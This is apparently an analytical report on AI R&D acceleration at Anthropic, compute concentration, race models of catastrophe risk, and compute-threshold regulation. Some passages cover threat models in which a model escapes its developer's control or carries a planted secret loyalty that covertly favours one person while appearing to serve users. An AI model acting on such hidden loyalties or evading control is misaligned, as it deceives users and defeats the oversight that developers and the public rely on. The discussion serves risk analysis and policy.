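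The AECI is the public evidence for the finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is less certain than this interval suggests and would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

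AI is not doing this research alone. METR found that it could not yet make major advances in the key parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Even so, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

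METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica notes. This may be the most important claim in the assessment, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic redacted the details of bottlenecks and forecasts, the estimates of algorithmic progress and several key intermediate measures, which are largely the numbers needed to estimate r. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety.

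Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private. In August, it reported publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In a confidential version of that report, it put its central estimate of the speed-up just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the confidential version.

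A factor of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

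### From a doubling to superintelligence within a year

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that for overall progress to double, researchers must speed up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

AI progress comes from more training compute as well as better methods. At the industry's usual rates, training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, for a combined factor of 30. Doubling the pace means a factor of 30 × 30, or 900, in a year. If training compute still grows only fivefold, better methods have to supply the remaining factor of 180, which is about 2.9 times their usual pace on a logarithmic scale. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

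Labour is only one input to finding those methods. If labour and experiment compute matter equally and experiment compute doesn't speed up, labour has to rise by the square of the acceleration, or about 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after some months the required increase is higher still. Cotra estimates that it is roughly tenfold, equivalent to every researcher doing ten days' work each day.

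If better models keep raising that uplift, each month of research achieves more than the last. Cotra's "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reaches a similar date for full recursive self-improvement. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's measurements of AI-led research and gets a somewhat later date. In his projection, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

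The extrapolation holds only if the doubling is real and mostly due to AI, and if the uplift keeps growing. If Anthropic sped up because it began large-scale reinforcement learning late, as nostalgebraist suggests, there is much less AI-driven speedup to compound. By Cotra's own reasoning, a constant tenfold uplift would not even sustain the doubled pace, because ideas would keep getting harder to find.

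The support for the tenfold figure is weak. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about twelvefold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. But METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. The 26% figure is also hard to reconcile with a tenfold uplift. If Claude had done 26% of the work instantly and people had done the rest at their old speed, research would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. To reach ten, AI would also have to make the human-led work more than seven times as fast. The 26% figure predates the newest models, so the share may have risen.

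Tadepalli accepts METR's doubling but disputes how much of it AI caused. If AI makes researchers ten times as productive, Anthropic has a strong reason to give them ten times as much compute for experiments. Under Greenblatt's formula, labour would then account for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%, which reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to 44%. METR is confident that training compute was not the cause, but compute for experiments is separate from compute for the final training run and could still have contributed.

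Tadepalli is right to separate compute from labour, but 45% looks too high for compute's share of the extra progress. Anthropic was already adding compute about as fast as it could get chips. If research used half of that compute, as at OpenAI, taking every chip away from customers would only have doubled research compute. A doubling of compute accounts for about a fifth of the extra progress when labour grows tenfold. Compute still matters a great deal at that share, because the same labour would have achieved less without it, and a limit on research compute would slow the loop.

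### Could software progress run away without more chips?

The public evidence puts r close to the level where the answer changes. Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to a rate of nearly $40 billion in late 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Suppose research compute grows that fast and research staff doubles each year. In Greenblatt's formula, the combined input grows 2.7-fold. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold, as Ho and colleagues estimated for the industry, then

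r = ln 6 / ln 2.7 ≈ 1.8

This estimate is right at the threshold of 1.8 for a developer whose experiment compute is fixed, and well above the threshold of 1 that applies if better algorithms proportionally reduce the compute each experiment needs. The inputs are too rough to determine whether the true value is above or below 1.8.

One objection is that such estimates of r are too high, because some methods improve efficiency more in larger training runs. Davidson gives an example with invented numbers. A developer finds a method that improves efficiency by 1.1 times at small scale, makes its training runs a thousand times larger over the following years, and then measures a fourfold gain from the same method. In a software intelligence explosion, training runs would stay about the same size, so the method would improve efficiency by only 1.1 times.

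Davidson accepts the objection but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months and training runs don't grow much in that time. In another invented example, a company trains a model on 10^25 FLOP one year and a better one on 3 × 10^25 the next. Matching the second model with the old methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. If the company tests them at the old scale instead, they are 2.5 times as efficient.

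How much that correction matters depends on the initial value of r. On a logarithmic scale, a drop from 3.3 to 2.5 lowers the growth rate by about a quarter, which would reduce an r of 1.8 to 1.4. The loop would then accelerate only if better algorithms also made experiments need much less compute. Davidson wants companies to publish their efficiency gains measured at the old scale, which would replace the invented numbers with real ones.

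Some doubt that labour can replace experiments as easily as these formulas assume. *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that engineers with AI can write and debug a test in hours instead of days, but still need cluster time, power and clean data to learn whether the idea works. Faster labour then mostly lengthens the queue for chips. In the extreme case, where every idea needs a fixed amount of compute and nobody can tell in advance which ideas are good, extra researchers add nothing once the chips are busy. Better judgement about which experiments to run would ease the shortage, so the models' research judgement matters more than how many copies of them are running.

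METR's tests provide some evidence for each side. A model's *time horizon* is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months and now reach up to 27 hours for public models. But according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results clearly useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

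Training data is scarce partly because reliable graders are scarce, and research is hard to grade because the value of a new direction may take months to become clear. AI researchers could build better graders for many tasks, and AI can speed up that work too. But they can't shorten the wait when feedback comes from a long training run or from outside the computer.

Human involvement sets a simpler limit. If people choose to do a tenth of the work themselves, such as deciding which ideas get a large run and checking what the agents did, research can't go more than ten times as fast, however quickly the models do the rest. A company can remove this limit by handing that work to the models too, and it will find it harder to keep people in charge if it believes a competitor is about to do so.

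## Why do so few firms build at this scale, and does that add to the risk?

Training GPT-6 Astra probably took the equivalent of about 650 million hours on an H100. At about $1.50 an hour, the long-contract price in August 2025, renting that much compute would cost roughly $1 billion. That excludes salaries, failed experiments and the chips needed to serve users once the model is finished.

Very few organisations can afford this. Some people fear that the companies at the frontier will neglect safety as they race each other, which is an argument for fewer developers or for an agreement among them. Others fear that whoever stays at the frontier will have too much power, which is an argument for more developers.

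### What keeps the number small

A training run costs the same however many people use the model. A company with 100 million paying customers can recover $1 billion by earning $10 from each, but a newcomer with 1 million customers would have to recover $1,000 from each. Marciniak (2026) argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that these fixed costs favour companies that can finance large projects themselves or reserve scarce capacity years in advance.

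Firms must promise to spend very large sums to reserve computing capacity. Anthropic's guaranteed payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total $276.2 billion, although Sean points out that Anthropic pays only as the cloud companies deliver. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its total obligations before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes. Chips promised to Anthropic aren't available to anyone else, and a startup with little revenue can't make a comparable promise.

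The cloud companies also help to fund the developers they supply. Amazon has invested $18 billion in Anthropic, and Google has an option to buy $10 billion of its shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Google can also tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). In return, Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, about six times what Amazon invested. Sales through the cloud companies' marketplaces also made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. A developer without such a partner has to find its chips, money and customers separately.

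Once a developer has customers, their payments help buy more compute. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. In the same period a year later, its revenue was much larger, at $16.3 billion, and it spent 55% of that on compute and infrastructure, which left more than $7 billion for other costs. Marciniak calls this a cumulative advantage, because compute leads to better models, which attract customers, whose money pays for more compute.

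The same cycle can run backwards. Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while its compute bills are largely fixed (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). If its revenue in the first half of 2026 had been a third lower and those bills the same, compute would have taken more than 80% of revenue.

These causes of concentration are well documented, at least for Anthropic, because the company had to disclose its contracts and accounts to investors. How long the advantage lasts is much less certain.

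### What works against concentration

The cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. If each year methods become six times as efficient and chips give 1.35 times as much performance per dollar, matching a model that cost $1 billion would cost about $120 million after one year and $15 million after two. A newcomer has to know the better methods, but many of them spread through publications and staff who change jobs.

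Leading the field gets more expensive over the same period. The compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, so even with the same improvement in hardware, the largest runs cost about 3.7 times as much each year. A newcomer can soon afford to train a model that matches last year's frontier, but matching the current frontier becomes harder to afford.

Open-weight models spare most users the cost of training their own. Kimi K2 Thinking came close to Grok 4 within months, and anyone with enough hardware can run it. This limits what frontier developers can charge for tasks that a free model does well enough. According to Epoch AI, demand for models such as DeepSeek's may also be surging. But a company still has to pay to train each open-weight model and then choose to publish it.

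*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes making better use of the thousands of smaller models that already exist. "Judge" models would rate others on qualities such as accuracy or legal knowledge, and a "router" would send each question to the most suitable one. A small team with an excellent medical model could then reach users who now take every question to one general assistant. Most of the paper's authors work at Martian, which develops model routing, and much of their case rests on analogies with the division of labour and the evolution of multicellular life. Routing also suits separate questions better than a week-long software project, where one model needs to keep track of everything.

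Companies with enough money can still enter, as SpaceXAI did, but those that rent their chips depend on owners that often compete with them.

### Could two developers end up with most of the world's compute?

By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute keeps quadrupling each year while the world's triples, their share grows by a third each year:

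share after t years = starting share × (4/3)^t

| Years | Starting at 20% | Starting at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 15% |
| 1 | 27% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 27% |
| 3 | 47% | 36% |
| 4 | 63% | 47% |
| 5 | 84% | 63% |

The lower starting point delays the result by only about a year. On the 20% path, everyone else's compute grows by just 28% in the fifth year, and by the sixth the formula gives a share above 100%.

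Once OpenAI and Anthropic use most of the world's chips, they can keep quadrupling their compute each year only if the whole industry quadruples its output each year. Computing power per dollar grows about 1.35 times a year, so spending would have to almost triple annually. Epoch AI estimates that it would start at perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, almost 1% of the world's annual economic output, and reach nearly $9 trillion two years later. Epoch AI concludes that this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. Otherwise, the two developers' compute will grow more slowly. Models can still improve, because even a constant budget adds chips every year and methods keep getting better.

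The projection is more useful for showing that present growth rates can't last than for forecasting an 84% share. It extends rates from a single year, and OpenAI's plans imply a slowdown. If "low double-digit" gigawatts means 12 by the end of 2027, its power capacity will grow about 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold. For the share to reach 84%, Google and Meta would also have to give up most of their chips to competitors. If they and SpaceXAI tried to grow just as fast, the five companies would need the entire total within about three years, since they already used roughly half of it.

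### Does competition make a catastrophe more likely?

*Superintelligence* usually means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that if every competitor places enormous value on building it first, a race would leave less time for alignment work and divert money and attention from safety. Officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of the AI if falling behind a rival seemed worse.

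In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, the economists Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) try to make this argument precise by modeling companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human-level abilities.) Speed raises a company's chance of being first, while safety lowers the chance that its system causes a disaster. When more companies share the same total resources, they put more into speed and the risk rises. Above a certain number, companies race even though reaching AGI is worth less than nothing to them on average.

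Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, attaches numbers to a similar race. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a constant share of its compute for capability research and puts 5% into safety. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. Each lab tries to maximise

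e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

H is the total hazard over the whole period and across labs, so e^(−H) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe. T is the lab's finishing date and r is its monthly discount rate. Π is the commercial prize for leading the market, p is the lab's chance of winning it, and B is what the lab is worth without it. Finishing earlier raises p only if the other labs don't speed up as well.

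Slowing down is useful in the model because safety research has more time to work. Let V be the reduction in H from one more month of delay. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint value would accept the month whenever V is at least r. With N competing labs, each accepts it only when

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Each lab ignores the harm a catastrophe would do to the others, so r becomes Nr. The last term is the prize a lab expects to lose to rivals, where κ measures how much an early finish improves a lab's odds of winning it and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the right-hand side is about 0.083. A racing lab therefore requires 33 times as much safety benefit to justify a month's delay as it would under a common rule.

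| Situation | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

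Gan assumed the 75% starting risk and the 18 months, taking both from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and chose κ so that three labs would put half their compute into research. With a starting risk of 25%, the common rule still lowers the risk to 3.8%, but the prize accounts for less of the difference. If the starting risk is below about 12%, no value of κ produces the assumed race.

The model also assumes that a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts all later hazards by almost two-thirds. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, waiting would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow them down. People may disagree about whether racing is dangerous because they disagree about how much anyone would learn from a delay.

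Gan fixes the safety share, so the model can't show competition cutting safety budgets. When Gan raises that share to 25% at every lab, the labs race faster in response, and the risk falls only from 75% to 54%. If one lab voluntarily slows to the common-rule level, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls about as far, to 57%.

Competition does not always lead to a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can see each other's progress and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible once the leading company's capabilities get ahead of it. Both companies race when the danger is low, but slow to the pace of safety knowledge out of self-interest when it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible.

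Suppose racing together would raise both companies' profits by 20% a year, and safety advances half as fast as the companies can. Starting from a safe position, they do better by slowing down together if the effective risk of disaster from racing exceeds (1 − 0.5) × 20%, or 10% a year. Even then, each may race because it expects the other to. Slowing down is also harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities, because one that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices. The companies in the model also know the risk, whereas real executives disagree about it.

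*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence from human behaviour. People played a two-player game in which unsafe moves paid more and brought faster progress, but raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. Falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe moves. Players had more reason to be careful than a lab would, because the risk in the game fell on the player who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe would also harm rivals and bystanders.

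The companies themselves have published little evidence on whether competition lowers the share of compute they give to safety. Gan (2026) recalls in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to spend 20% of the compute it had secured by then on aligning superintelligence over four years. If that meant its capacity at the end of 2023, the pledge came to little more than 1% of its capacity two years later. Anthropic used 6% of its research compute for safety in one week of July 2026, which also looks low next to a proposal by Bengio and colleagues, cited by Gan, that at least a third of AI research budgets go to safety. But a low share doesn't show that competition lowered it. Showing that would take figures for several companies over several years, which they haven't published.

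### Could a few people gain unchecked power?

A coup normally needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can leak an order to the press or refuse to carry it out. If AI systems did their jobs, whoever controlled the systems would need far fewer allies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists loyal automated armies and bureaucracies among the main dangers, drawing on work by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on whether a small group could use AI to seize power.

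Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that someone might give a model a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve its users but favours one person when it matters. Rival developers make this harder because they employ people with the skill to detect it and a reason to expose it. Rivals also have to sell their best models to compete, so the rest of society gets similar tools. A single leading developer could keep its best system to itself.

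Even a small lead might be enough if progress speeds up. Suppose one group is three months ahead of another on the same growth curve. If capability doubles every year, the leader is 1.2 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every three months, the leader is twice as capable, and if it doubles every three weeks, about 20 times. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues more generally that the ratio between leader and follower increases when growth itself accelerates. The follower can narrow the gap by copying or stealing the leader's methods. The calculation also matters only if AI research speeds up that much without running into a shortage of chips.

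*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not show that a catastrophe will happen. Anyone who predicts one also needs to explain how influence would become harmful and why the usual corrections would fail. The coup argument explains the harm well, but its case that corrections would fail depends on future systems that are far more trusted and more widely installed than today's. Frontier developers also depend on other companies at present. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, and SpaceX can take back a large part of Anthropic's capacity with 90 days' notice. The companies that own the chips could stop a developer if they noticed in time and were not involved.

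Ownership terms already concentrate some control at Anthropic. Rijo reports that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities that own part of the company, and that Amazon cannot hold more than 12%. Terms like these can protect a company's mission from investors who want faster profits, but they also leave fewer people able to overrule its chief executive.

Companies can also exercise a milder kind of power than a coup. Marciniak calls it private governance, meaning that a company's contracts and technical decisions act like public rules that the people affected can't negotiate. For example, a model developer can decide which research its terms allow, or suspend an account that a business depends on. Marciniak finds the danger greatest when people need the service, can't easily replace it, can't see how decisions are made, and have nowhere to appeal, rather than simply when the company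 is large.

### What outsiders can no longer check

Independent researchers could once repeat important experiments. At $1.50 an hour, renting the compute to train Chinchilla again would cost about $600,000, which a well-funded university could afford, but no university could afford the $1 billion for GPT-6 Astra. Marciniak notes that researchers may be formally free to study frontier systems but lack the material means. Many also rely on cloud credits from the companies they ought to be checking, which can steer them towards topics that suit those companies.

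This loss of scrutiny is already happening. Developers keep the training compute of many leading models private, and Anthropic redacted key evidence from METR's assessment. If Fudenberg and Koh are right about hidden capabilities, secrecy also makes any agreement to slow down harder to keep.

Outsiders can still test finished models and study open-weight ones in detail. But they can't easily find out what a developer tried and abandoned, or how a model behaved before its final training, unless the company decides to report it.

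When many services use the same few models, their failures coincide. Suppose a hospital has a main system and a backup, each down 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. If both use the same model, they may be down together 1% of the time, or more than three days a year. A hidden flaw in a popular model would likewise give thousands of companies the same wrong answer.

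Buying from two developers may not solve this, because competing models can rely on the same cloud company or chip supplier, as Marciniak warns. Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI all use Colossus 2, so a fire or power failure there could affect three apparently separate suppliers. The harm would depend on how many users had kept a working alternative.

### The case for a small number of developers

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that concentration makes frontier AI easier to regulate. Frontier training needs huge, expensive and visible buildings, so governments can focus on five to ten companies. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each of the controlled goods used in nuclear programmes has between 6 and 59. A government could make access to chips depend on following safety rules, and a company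 that refused would have trouble finding another supplier.

A small group can also reach an agreement more easily than a large one, and more easily notice when a member breaks it. Adding developers can add risk even if each one is careful. As an invented example, if five developers each independently have a 5% chance a year of letting a dangerous model escape their control, the chance that at least one does is 23%. With fifty developers it is 92%. Open-weight models add to this risk because nobody can recall them.

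Belfield acknowledges that the case depends on training compute driving progress, so large improvements in algorithms would weaken it. Better methods since 2024 have weakened it somewhat. The few companies at the frontier are easy to watch, but more companies can match them a year or two later, and watching all of those is harder. Concentration is therefore more likely to give governments time to prepare for a dangerous ability than to stop it from spreading.

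The nuclear comparison has limits too. Inspectors can measure uranium, and its uses are fairly narrow, but the same chips can train a dangerous model or recommend videos. Large companies can also use their size to resist regulation. A government that relies on one of them for defence or much of its economic growth may hesitate to punish it.

### One joint project or wider access?

Some people would concentrate development further by combining frontier developers into a single project. Belfield proposes a partnership between companies and the governments of the United States and its allies, which would start with a pilot and gradually take in the remaining frontier projects. Training would move to facilities with extensive security controls, and access to advanced chips would be one reason to join. Belfield expects such a project to be safer and more legitimate than one run by a technology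 company or a single country.

Forethought, a research organisation, tentatively concluded that a single Western AI project would be worse than several. Western companies would no longer race each other, but China might respond by merging its own efforts and speeding up. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money for security. It would also be a more valuable target, so attacks on it might be more serious and come earlier.

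Forethought judged against centralising mainly because of the risk of concentrated power. A centralised project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and its charter could limit what it could do. But its leaders or the government could later withdraw these concessions, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling good products to survive. Forethought stressed how uncertain this judgement was, and warned that no one should be very confident that centralising would be good.

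Including more countries changes who holds the power but doesn't necessarily spread it. Forethought returned to the idea in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which it describes as closer to work in progress than its usual publications. One part, *An international project to develop AGI*, includes a draft treaty in plain English. Another, *AGI and World Government*, warns that the project's governing board would by default have the final say over the project's AI systems and any systems they build. If superintelligence followed quickly, the board could gain a decisive advantage over every other institution, including the governments that appointed it.

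Proposals for wider access would make power less concentrated but increase the number of developers. In Gan's model, complete openness could also end the race. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real labs publish late and keep some findings private, and anything they publish also reaches foreign competitors. The result is therefore more useful for explaining why labs race than for predicting what would happen if they released their models now.

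Marciniak favours public research capacity, services that customers can switch between easily, and enforceable rights to challenge decisions. A public cluster of 10,000 H100s would cost around $130 million a year to rent. It could repeat the Chinchilla training run in under two days but would need more than seven years to repeat GPT-6 Astra's. Researchers could use it to test published methods and examine open-weight models thoroughly, but they would still need access to the developers' own systems to check frontier models.

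A public cluster combined with protected access for outside inspectors looks like a better first step than a merger or full openness. It addresses the well-documented loss of scrutiny without spreading dangerous models or putting one board in charge. The arguments for a merger rely on race models with assumed risk levels, while the strongest arguments against it rely on comparisons with past coups and on AI systems that don't exist yet. A merger would also be much harder to undo than an inspection programme if its supporters were wrong.

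## Can limits on compute or training loss contain the risk?

Any limit on AI development, including an inspection programme, needs a way to decide which models it covers. Governments have mostly used compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which extra duties apply to a model or its developer. OpenAI has proposed limits on pretraining loss instead. Other proposals would cap research compute, or make developers wait before they use a new model to build the next one.

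### Why regulators chose training compute

A regulator wants to know about a dangerous model before anyone can use it, and training compute is one of the few useful numbers available that early. The developer chooses the number of parameters (N) and tokens (D) before the run begins, so it can estimate the compute, 6ND, in advance. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that outsiders can check the figure. A company that rents out chips knows how many it supplied and for how long, without seeing the model. A developer that uses less compute to avoid a threshold will also get a weaker model if its methods stay the same.

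A compute threshold also exempts small firms. On H100s rented at $1.50 an hour each and running at 40% of peak speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $100 million, and one of 10^25 FLOP costs about $10 million. Few universities or startups spend that much on a single model.

| Rule | Threshold | Duties above it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
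| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents; large developers must also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP | Tell the government about training plans, security measures and the results of safety tests | Issued in October 2023, rescinded in January 2025 |

None of these rules caps the size of a training run. The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses systemic risk, but the provider can try to rebut this, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold. The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026) that fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

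Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, because later training usually added about 1% to the total. The EU law's recitals also count fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, and SB 53 counts reinforcement learning. The broader count is now the better measure, because reinforcement learning can take a much larger share of the total than before, as it did for Grok 4.

### How quickly a fixed line goes out of date

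Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the compute needed to reproduce that ability falls to about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP after two.

| Years later | Training compute needed | H100s needed to finish in six months | Cost at $1.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
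| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 16,000 | $104 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 2,600 | $17 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 440 | $3 million |

With a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, the training compute needed to match the model falls below California's threshold almost immediately and below the EU's after about 15 months. With a threefold gain, it would still be just above the EU threshold after two years. The sixfold figure also includes gains from longer reasoning, so someone who matches the model with less training compute may need more compute at inference.

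Most of Anthropic's 2026 models already do not exceed SB 53's compute threshold, since the company has disclosed that they took no more than 10^26 FLOP each. That figure includes reinforcement learning, so the law's broader count of training compute doesn't change the result. A developer has to publish a report on a new model only if that model is above the threshold. Anthropic still has to publish a safety framework if it has trained at least one model that large, but a company that kept every model below 10^26 FLOP would have no obligations under the law, however capable its models were. The EU's lower threshold may still cover many of the Claude models. Starting in January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definition of a frontier model.

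Treaties have a harder problem, because inspectors have to find the chips before anyone can count FLOP. backslashN cites Plan A, a proposed international agreement under which countries would publish their algorithmic advances. Publication is supposed to be safe under the plan because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use those advances. If a frontier model needs less than 10^26 FLOP, many more clusters are large enough. At about 690 H100s per megawatt, the 16,000 chips in the first row of the table draw some 23 megawatts, a small fraction of what the largest sites use. The 440 chips in the last row draw less than one megawatt and would fit in an ordinary commercial building. Another commenter in the thread concludes that covert projects are easier than the plan's designers assumed, so a pause couldn't last as long.

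Vladimir Nesov replied there that the answer depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. He guesses that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that reproducing it with methods discovered since would still take about 10^26. Matching the newer Fable 5.2 would take more. A secret project would also need chips for experiments, unless it could read the methods in published papers, as it could under Plan A.

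Monitoring large clusters can't contain a new capability for long. A lasting treaty would have to track chips from the factory onward and probably slow the spread of better methods.

### How many models will cross the lines?

A fixed threshold also covers more models as compute gets cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected the total compute available for AI, estimated the share that would go to training released models, and divided that share among large and small models in the proportions seen between 2017 and 2023.

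| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Its median forecast for 2030 was 235. The scenarios differ mostly in how much developers invest. The largest cluster in 2030 costs $30 billion in the conservative scenario, $200 billion in the median one and $1 trillion in the aggressive one. Epoch AI counted a model and its later versions once, so a regulator that treated each version separately would have more models to examine.

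Both forecasts predate Anthropic's disclosure and relied on public estimates of training compute. If those estimates were also too high for other developers, fewer models will cross each threshold than forecast. Regulators would then have less work, but only because capable models fell below the thresholds.

Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that includes every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, a much easier number to supervise. The largest run, GPT-6 Astra, used about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would now be 9.4 × 10^25 and would miss many of the Claude models that SB 53 misses. It would also rise about fivefold a year if the largest runs kept growing at their usual rate, so a model that needed supervision one year could fall below it the next without having become any safer.

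### A first filter

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that training compute is a doubtful proxy for risk and that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she had misjudged the purpose of thresholds, and that compute should serve only as an initial filter. They think a company whose model exceeds a threshold should have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results should determine which safeguards it needs. They accept that some models trained with little compute could be dangerous.

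This defence works well when the filter catches a harmless model, because the developer loses some time and money on tests. But if the filter misses a dangerous model, the regulator may never ask for tests at all, and Hooker's objection on this point has grown stronger since 2024. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, but at a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 36 in two years. Caputo (2025) also notes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that many frontier AI laws assume capability comes from scaling up pretraining, while developers have turned to other sources of progress such as reasoning at inference.

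Regulators may need to move a compute threshold up or down over time. Heim and Koessler point out that better methods are a reason to lower it, but cheaper chips bring smaller companies over it, and evidence that models of a certain size are harmless would be a reason to raise it. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and advise governments to make sure they can replace the metric as well as update the number.

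A compute threshold works better with a second trigger based on capability. For example, a law could also cover any model that scores close to the current frontier on a broad capability index, whatever its training compute. This would let regulators identify models that the compute threshold misses, though later than a compute threshold would, because a model has to be trained before it can be tested.

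### Limiting pretraining loss

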